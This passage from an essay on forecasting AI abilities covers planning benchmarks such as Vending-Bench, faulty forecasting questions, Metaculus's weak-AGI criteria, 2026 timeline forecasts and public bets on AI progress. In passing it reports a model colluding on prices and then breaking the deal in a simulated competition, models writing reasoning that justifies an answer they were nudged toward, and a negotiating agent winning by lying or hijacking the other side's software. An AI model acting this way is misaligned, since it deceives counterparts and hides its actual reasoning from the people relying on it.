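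For longer plans, the written reasoning of newer models is probably more relevant. Shojaee and colleagues extracted every candidate solution from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning. On moderately hard puzzles, wrong candidates tended to come first and correct ones later, which looks like considering future steps before acting. But written reasoning isn't always an accurate record of how a model reached its answer. Maar and colleagues cite studies in which models nudged toward a wrong answer wrote reasoning to justify it. Researchers could test whether a written plan affects the final answer by editing a candidate plan in the middle of the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes to match.

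### Running a simulated business

Nothing unexpected happens in these puzzles while the solver is thinking, but most planning that people care about requires coping with surprises. *Vending-Bench* (2025), from the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, is a longer and more open-ended task in which an AI agent runs a simulated vending machine business. The agent researches products, emails suppliers, checks its stock and its bank balance, and instructs a second agent that fills the machine and sets prices.

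A second version lasts a full simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the agent's money at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, and the top models have made only a small fraction of that.

In a competitive version, three agents ran rival machines on the same busy street. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it. The human-level estimate of $63,000 is for a business without these competitors, and it is based on what a good strategy could earn, not on the result of a person who played for a year. We therefore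 can't conclude that Claude reached 18% of the human level.

Models that match the best planning software on formal tasks still seem to fall far short of a good shopkeeper. They may be unable to plan when the situation is uncertain, but an agent can also lose money because it forgets an order, uses a tool wrongly, believes a dishonest supplier or stops paying attention after several months. Epoch AI accurately describes the benchmark as a measure of whether an agent can stay coherent and run a business profitably. Calling it a planning benchmark would attribute to planning alone a result that depends on all these abilities. The length of the task doesn't show that it tests planning, just as a long METR time horizon doesn't show that an agent looks far ahead.

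Chance also affects the results. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) notes that language models play the suppliers in both versions of Vending-Bench, so the same agent can get different replies on each run. The suppliers in E-Commerce Bench behave reproducibly, which makes it easier to tell whether an agent did better because of skill or luck.

Results from real businesses are even harder to interpret. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop, which lost money in the first phase and did better in the second. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that the second phase introduced a newer model, new instructions, more tools and additional roles together. Better planning may have contributed to the improvement, but better record-keeping may have too.

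A forecaster who wants to know whether AI will run small businesses doesn't need to separate these abilities, because running a business requires them all. To support a claim about planning, researchers would have to change the simulation so that only looking ahead helps. Suppose a machine sells 20 drinks a day and deliveries take ten days. An agent that orders 400 drinks whenever its stock falls to 200 will never run out, even without thinking about the future. If the researchers then announce on day 100 that a festival will triple sales for ten days, starting on day 130, an agent that keeps following this rule will run out during the festival, while one that plans will place a larger order by day 120.

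The researchers could run the same simulation without the announcement, to check that the agent doesn't build up stock regardless. They could also keep the announcement in view for half of the runs. If the agent stocked up only in those runs, its problem in the others was memory. If it failed to stock up in either half, even when ordering only required typing a number, poor planning would be a much more plausible explanation.

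## Writing a forecast about a loosely defined ability

A researcher who finds a flaw in a planning test can change the simulation and run it again, but someone who writes a forecasting question usually gets one attempt. Changing the wording after people have bet is unfair to anyone who relied on it. A question about 2030 also has to apply to AI systems that nobody has built yet.

### Ambiguous questions and misaligned questions

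*Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) describes three kinds of faulty question: ambiguous, misaligned and uncompelling. An uncompelling question is one that too few forecasters care to answer. An ambiguous question leaves it unclear which events count. In 2016, Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of a cultured animal product for less than $100 by the end of 2021. One candidate was a company's test kitchen that initially gave its cultured meat away. The bettors had not settled what counted as a restaurant, as selling or as "regularly", so they had to appoint an arbiter, who was unsure of the ruling even after making it.

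A *misaligned* question can be clear, but its literal wording doesn't match what it was meant to ask. Traders on the site Tradesports bet on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did launch one, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. The department declined to comment, so the people who had correctly predicted the launch lost.

Fixing one fault can worsen the other. If the rules had let a trusted arbiter decide whether a launch took place, the missile question would have been resolved correctly. But forecasters would then have to predict the arbiter's opinion in any doubtful case, and a dishonest arbiter could bet on the question and rule in their own favor. Naming a single official source removes that discretion, but then nobody can correct the result when the source stays silent. The choice is harder for AI abilities because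 no official source reports whether AI has become funny. The question's author will probably have to choose between a benchmark, which is more precise, and somebody's judgment, which can stay closer to the ability.

As Gil points out, a misaligned question can still be informative if forecasters ignore the fine print. The missile traders seem to have bet as though any launch would be confirmed, so their prices reflected the chance of a launch. If they had studied the rules, the prices would also have reflected the Pentagon's press policy. Readers of a published probability seldom know whether the forecasters considered the fine print.

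### Metaculus's question about weakly general AI

The best-known attempt to pin down general AI in a forecasting question is on the site Metaculus. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked for the date when someone would announce a single system that could do all of the following:

1. Pass a Turing test reliably, at the standard set for the Loebner Silver Prize.
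2. Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as WinoGrande.
3. Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
4. Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during the game. This prevents a developer from meeting the criteria with four separate programs behind one interface.

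Forecasters have objected to several of these requirements. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent, a judge trying to identify the machine. In a related market on the site Manifold, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet on "no" because of the Atari game and the requirement for a unified system. "Industry experts" were to decide the outcome, and another trader refused to bet, saying such experts are biased. A more basic complaint is that people quote the date as a forecast of AGI, when it is a forecast of four particular results.

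A system could easily have the abilities this question is meant to test without meeting its exact terms. Practice exams are widely available online, so the leading models have probably trained on far more than ten SATs. GPT-5.6 Sol might therefore not qualify on school mathematics, even though it proved the cycle double cover conjecture. The Loebner contest last ran in 2019, so someone would have to decide what would have won its prize. A model that masters the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 could very probably learn an Atari game, but the question can't resolve until somebody tries it and announces the result.

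A system could also pass a forecast's tests without having the ability they are meant to measure. A company could train one model on small talk, pronoun puzzles, school mathematics and Atari games, and it might pass all four tests but be unable to do a week of ordinary office work. People have the same worry about Metaculus's more demanding question on general AI. In *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a small play-money market on Manifold, traders put the chance at 76% that the system that satisfies that question will be one the market's creator would not call AGI.

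The forecast date for weak AGI has moved later even as models have improved. When the Manifold market on weak AGI opened, the Metaculus estimate was October 18, 2025. A 2025 copy of the Metaculus question shows a median of April 19, 2027, and by the end of October 2025 the median was October 17, 2027. Forecasters may have become more pessimistic about AI, but they may also have realized that nobody was hurrying to run the Atari test on a model that met the other conditions. *The Threshold of Weak AGI* (Smith, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick judged that only one criterion remained. If he was right, the date then depended almost entirely on a single test, which is a narrow basis for a forecast about generality.

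A question about what companies *claim* avoids this testing. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that a major AI laboratory would claim in 2025 that it had developed AGI. The same question about 2026 would have been much harder to settle. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He gave no definition or test, and it isn't obvious whether a president's personal opinion counts as a claim by his company.

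### Two wordings, 69 years apart

Small differences in wording can change forecasts by decades. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to accomplish every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others when, for every *occupation*, people could build machines to carry it out better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

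The definitions don't explain this gap. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what companies would adopt. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or very nearly. Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ so much. One possibility is that the researchers asked about occupations had first considered several particular jobs, such as surgeon, and named one they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking of a hard case may have made automating every occupation seem harder.

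The researchers had asked the same question about tasks a year earlier and got a date of 2060. The forecast therefore moved by 13 years over a year that included the release of ChatGPT, and by 69 years when the wording changed. Anyone who quotes the date from only one wording is reporting the effect of that wording along with what researchers believe. A question writer can easily check for such effects by giving two versions to random halves of the forecasters.

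### Two forecasts from 2026

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. The group defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the best human researchers without AI. It also forecasts "top-expert-dominating AI", which is closer to what most people mean by AGI. Five months earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported much later dates from a large panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with excellent forecasting records.

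| | Lifland and colleagues | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Better than top human experts | Better than a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 |
| Range of work | Virtually all tasks | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Further requirements | – | On sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labor |
| What decides it | – | More than half of the panel agrees that it exists |
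| Assumption behind the date | No substantial deliberate slowdown | It happens before 2100 |
| Forecast | 35–65% before 2028 | Median of 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) |

The dates aren't directly comparable, because the panel's apply only if AGI arrives this century, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Those experts put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier in that case. Multiplying the two gives 0.8 × 0.25, or about a 20% chance by 2039 without the condition. By the same method, the date by which the chance reaches 50% is not 2050 but around 2057. (This is approximate, since the median answers to two questions need not come from the same people.)

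Some of the remaining gap comes from the definitions. A system might outperform top experts in a laboratory for a year or two before it is on sale at the required price, and the panel might take another year to agree. The AI Futures Project's forecast also leaves out the possibility of a deliberate slowdown. But its standard of skill is higher, which should make its date later. If we allow three years for release, price and agreement, and a 50% chance of a slowdown that prevents AGI for decades, the middle of the group's range moves from 50% before 2028 to 25% before 2031. The experts' figure was 20% by 2039. Even with these generous allowances, most of the disagreement is about how fast AI will improve.

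The groups also had different information. By November, METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and had guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues call this the biggest reason for their update. As recently as August, their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of an acceleration that large below 4%. The update therefore relies heavily on an uncertain estimate, since METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. But news since May can't fully explain the difference between the groups' forecasts, because even before METR's estimate appeared, Lifland and colleagues expected much earlier dates than the panel did.

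Some evidence suggests that the panel underestimates the pace of AI progress. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that the longest METR time horizon at 80% success would be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. These results make dates around 2050 look too late, but they don't establish that 2027 is right, because much of the evidence concerns software and AI research, while the AI Futures Project's forecast covers virtually all tasks.

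The group has had trouble with its own proxies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that the group's model had used METR's time horizons to predict when AI would replace human programmers, although nobody knew how long a horizon this would require, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The group therefore added estimates of how much AI was speeding up programmers' work. The panel's organizers have a different problem, because a footnote to their report gives a second definition of AGI that requires outperforming the *top* human on the vast majority of non-physical work. Each group could remove much of the ambiguity by also making forecasts under the other's definition.

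### Alexander's bet on five pictures

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that AI would master image compositionality within three years. *Compositionality* here means combining objects and their properties as described. The image models of the time might draw an astronaut, a fox and some lipstick, but put the lipstick on the astronaut when asked to put it on the fox. Vitor thought fixing this would take a real understanding of meaning.

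They agreed on five descriptions. One was of a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail, in the style of digital art. A model would get ten attempts at each. Alexander would win if at least one attempt was right in every particular for three of the five, and the pseudonymous writer Gwern would settle any disagreement. Alexander tells what followed in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*:

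| Date | Model | Descriptions drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available at the time | 0 |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 3 according to Alexander, 1 according to Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 according to Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Google Imagen 3 | 3 according to Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 |

Alexander announced after three months that he had won, and his readers objected. Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labeling company Surge AI, had his staff examine the pictures, and they found that the basketball was more orange than red and that the llama had no clear bell on its tail. Alexander accepted this and waited. The descriptions were also ambiguous. One has a man "looking at a cat wearing a top hat", and Chen notes in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that the raters had to agree on who was wearing the hat. Raters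 also differed over Imagen 3. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3* gives it four out of five.

Other forecasters were predicting a judge's decision. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) specified that an image model had to win "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction", and forecasters gave this a 90% chance. The figure on prediction markets was 62%. The answer was no, because the best result fell one picture short, and some traders were furious with Chen. They may have been right about how fast image models were improving but wrong about how strictly he would judge the pictures.

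In 2025 Gwern agreed that Alexander had won the bet, adding that he was willing to call the ball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of generative AI, accepts the result but denies that it shows mastery. He points out that the descriptions had been public for three years, so they could have been in developers' training data. When he asked GPT-4o for a new scene with five characters, including a one-armed person and a bear with three heads, it failed four times in a row.

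The bet's terms required much less than mastery. A model that draws each scene correctly only 20% of the time has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of producing at least one correct picture in ten attempts, and about a 99% chance of succeeding on at least three of the five descriptions. GPT-4o did better than the bet required by getting all five right on the first try. Marcus also reports that it correctly drew a new scene of similar difficulty, a scientist at a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, so contamination is unlikely to be the whole explanation. GPT-4o could combine three or four elements reliably enough to win the bet, but it failed to combine ten when Alexander tried a more complicated description of his own.

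### The bet on ten tasks

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (December 30, 2024) sets out a larger bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. It lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, mastering a new video game and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Three require work of Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel caliber. The loser gives money to a charity the winner chooses, $2,000 if Marcus loses and $20,000 if Brundage loses. At those odds, Brundage should accept only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%.

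This bet avoids some of the faults of Alexander's. The films and novels must be new to the system, which makes contamination less likely. Each task must be achievable with around $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, and the bet rules out using ten entirely separate systems. Most usefully, the two men agreed beforehand that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, so neither can easily dismiss the result.

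The drawback is more ambiguity. A panel of judges with broad discretion will decide what is "Oscar-caliber", and reasonable judges could disagree about any screenplay. The vague tasks are also crucial to the result, because Brundage can miss only two tasks and three require prize-caliber work. He needs at least one of those three even if AI does everything else, so AI could take over most office work and he might still lose.

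Marcus and Brundage have also had to clarify their terms. The original mathematics task was to turn arbitrary proofs into a form that a computer can check. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, they limited it to proofs that build on existing libraries of formal mathematics, and suggested a test of 20 papers in which the system must succeed on every one. These changes made the task clearer, but requiring success on every paper is very strict. A system that succeeds on 95% of such papers would get all 20 right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

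In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put Marcus's chance of winning at 83%. The bet still has a year left. AI has advanced a lot since then, and AGI Society reports that OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra to formalize and verify another model's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. When Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, Marcus cited the bet's ten tasks in reply. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus called the model's ARC-AGI results impressive but not proof of AGI, and expected the model to have many problems with open-ended work.

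### From the proxy to the ability

Both bets were about proxies, and a forecaster who has estimated the chance of a proxy has one more step to take. Suppose there is a 60% chance that an AI system will meet the written criteria by the deadline. If it does, the forecaster thinks it 50% likely that AI has the ability. If not, the forecaster still gives the ability a 10% chance, because the test might be unfair or nobody might run it. The chance of the ability is then

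0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.34

or 34%. Anyone who quotes the 60% as the chance of the ability overstates it by 26 percentage points. In 30% of cases (0.60 × 0.50) the question resolves Yes without the ability, which is a *false pass*, and in 4% (0.40 × 0.10) it resolves No although AI has the ability.

News about the proxy should also have less effect on beliefs about the ability. If a surprising result raises the proxy's chance from 60% to 90%, the ability's chance rises only from 34% to 46%. Each point added to the proxy's chance adds 0.4 points to the ability's, because the ability has a 50% chance if the proxy is met and a 10% chance if it isn't. That 40-point gap represents the proxy's construct validity in the forecast, and it ranges from zero for a worthless proxy to 100 points for a perfect one.

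The 50% and the 10% are guesses, and forecasters can't learn whether they were good unless somebody later decides whether AI really had the ability. But leaving them out amounts to assuming they are 100% and 0%.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to ask about several proxies, so that a quirk of one affects the overall forecast less. Gil cites the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, which had forecasters predict a range of well-defined indicators of what it cared about. But forecasters have limited attention to divide among the questions, and proxies with the same weakness add little. How the proxies are combined also matters. If a system with the ability would pass each of four independent tests 80% of the time, it would pass all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The Metaculus question also requires a system to pass every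 test, which protects against false passes but makes it easy to miss a system that qualifies in spirit.

*Hurtling through 2026* uses two proxies for each ability, deliberately making one easy and the other hard. The hard proxy for game writing is to turn a one-paragraph request into a text adventure with ten hours of play as good as a named classic. If AI has met the easy proxy but not the hard one, readers know roughly how capable it is, but a bet on the ability can no longer be settled with a single Yes or No.

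An *expert panel* can follow a question's intent when its wording fails, as Gwern did with the yellowish ball. But forecasters then have to predict how the panel will judge. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise an earlier report, *Introducing LEAP*, after an error over a question about what its panel would say. Expecting 25% of a panel to choose "rapid progress" is different from giving rapid progress a 25% chance, because forecasters might all be certain that exactly a quarter of the panel will choose it. Panels can also raise their standards as AI improves, so it helps to appoint the members and write down their instructions at the start.

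*Shared definitions* save question writers from inventing their own and make forecasts comparable. In 2019 Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber published the *AI Forecasting Dictionary*, a collection of standard interpretations of AI terms for use in forecasting questions. If the two groups of 2026 had used the same definition, nobody would have to estimate how much of their disagreement comes from wording. But a definition written for general use may not fit any question exactly, and any mistake in it affects every question that uses it. Definitions also become outdated. In 2019, for example, a writer had no reason to say whether an AI's score should count if its developer had supplied special software for managing the model's memory.

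A *held-out test*, whose questions the developers haven't seen, addresses Marcus's objection about public descriptions. ARC Prize uses one for its official ARC-AGI-3 scores. Running the test is expensive; GPT-6 Astra's run in the standard harness cost $26,000. The questions also become less secret with use, because the tester has to send them to the company's model. Outsiders can't check a secret test for faulty questions, which is a serious drawback given how many faults OpenAI's audits found in public tests.

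Finally, the author can state in advance what would count as a false pass, for example a negotiator that wins by hijacking the other side's software. This takes almost no effort and prevents the worst disputes. But authors can only exclude tricks they have thought of, and a long list of vague exclusions gives the loser an excuse to reject any result. Other people are good at finding loopholes when given a reason to look, so the prediction market Polymarket has paid bounties of hundreds of dollars for finding flaws in a question's wording.

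False-pass conditions are worth including in most questions because they take little effort to write. Held-out tests are worth the money when developers have a reason to train for the test. A panel is most useful for deciding cases that the written criteria don't cover.

### The negotiation forecast rewritten

The sentence "by 2030 AI will be a good negotiator" was too ambiguous to bet on. The stricter version, which required winning an average of more than half of the gains in 200 price negotiations with professional buyers, is much clearer but badly misaligned. It covers only price, it lets an agent win by lying or by hidden commands, and it ignores whether anyone would deal with the agent again. It also doesn't say what happens if nobody runs the test. A better version would be narrower about the job and broader about the skill:

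- **Intent.** An AI system that businesses can buy negotiates routine purchases about as well as an experienced professional buyer.
- **Test.** Before the end of 2030, an independent group runs 400 negotiations with professional salespeople. The AI handles a random 200, and buyers with at least five years' experience handle the rest. Half concern price alone and half concern several issues. The group writes the cases after the system's training has ended and keeps them private.
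- **Threshold.** The AI's average share of the surplus is no more than 0.05 below the professionals'. The proportion of salespeople who choose to deal with the same buyer again, in a further paid round, is no more than ten percentage points lower.
- **Elicitation.** The group may use any software that businesses can buy, but nobody may edit the AI's messages.
- **False passes.** The result doesn't count if the AI used hidden commands, saw the other side's private limits, or made false statements of fact in more negotiations than the professionals did.
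- **Fallback.** If nobody has run such a test, three judges named at the start rule on the intent and publish their reasons.

The allowance of 0.05 accounts for chance variation. If the share has a standard deviation of 0.30 across negotiations, the standard error of the difference between two groups of 200 is 0.30 × √(2/200), or 0.03. Without the allowance, an AI exactly as good as the professionals would fail this part of the threshold half the time. With it, such an AI would pass about 95% of the time, and one whose true share was 0.10 lower would pass only about 5% of the time.

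The test needs about 600 paid sessions, one for each negotiation with the AI and two for each between people. At $150 a session that is $90,000, and quite possibly nobody will fund it. The author should therefore ask a second question about how likely the fallback is, so that forecasters can say how much of their estimate is about the judges. A question this long will also discourage some forecasters, which Gil counts as a fault in its own right. Because the salespeople know they are in an experiment, it also remains uncertain whether the results would apply to a company's real suppliers.

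Suppose a forecaster gives the older version an 80% chance of resolving Yes, with the ability 40% likely if it does and 5% likely if it doesn't. For the rewritten version, the figures are 40%, 75% and 5%. The chance of the ability is the same either way:

0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.33

0.40 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.33

The headline probability has halved, though the forecaster's opinion of AI hasn't changed. A reader who took the headline for the chance of a good AI negotiator would overestimate that chance by 47 percentage points with the older question and by 7 with the new one. The chance of a false pass falls from 48% to 10%, while the chance of missing a real ability rises from 1% to 3%. Publishing all three figures with the question would let readers do this calculation themselves and replace any figure they disagree with.
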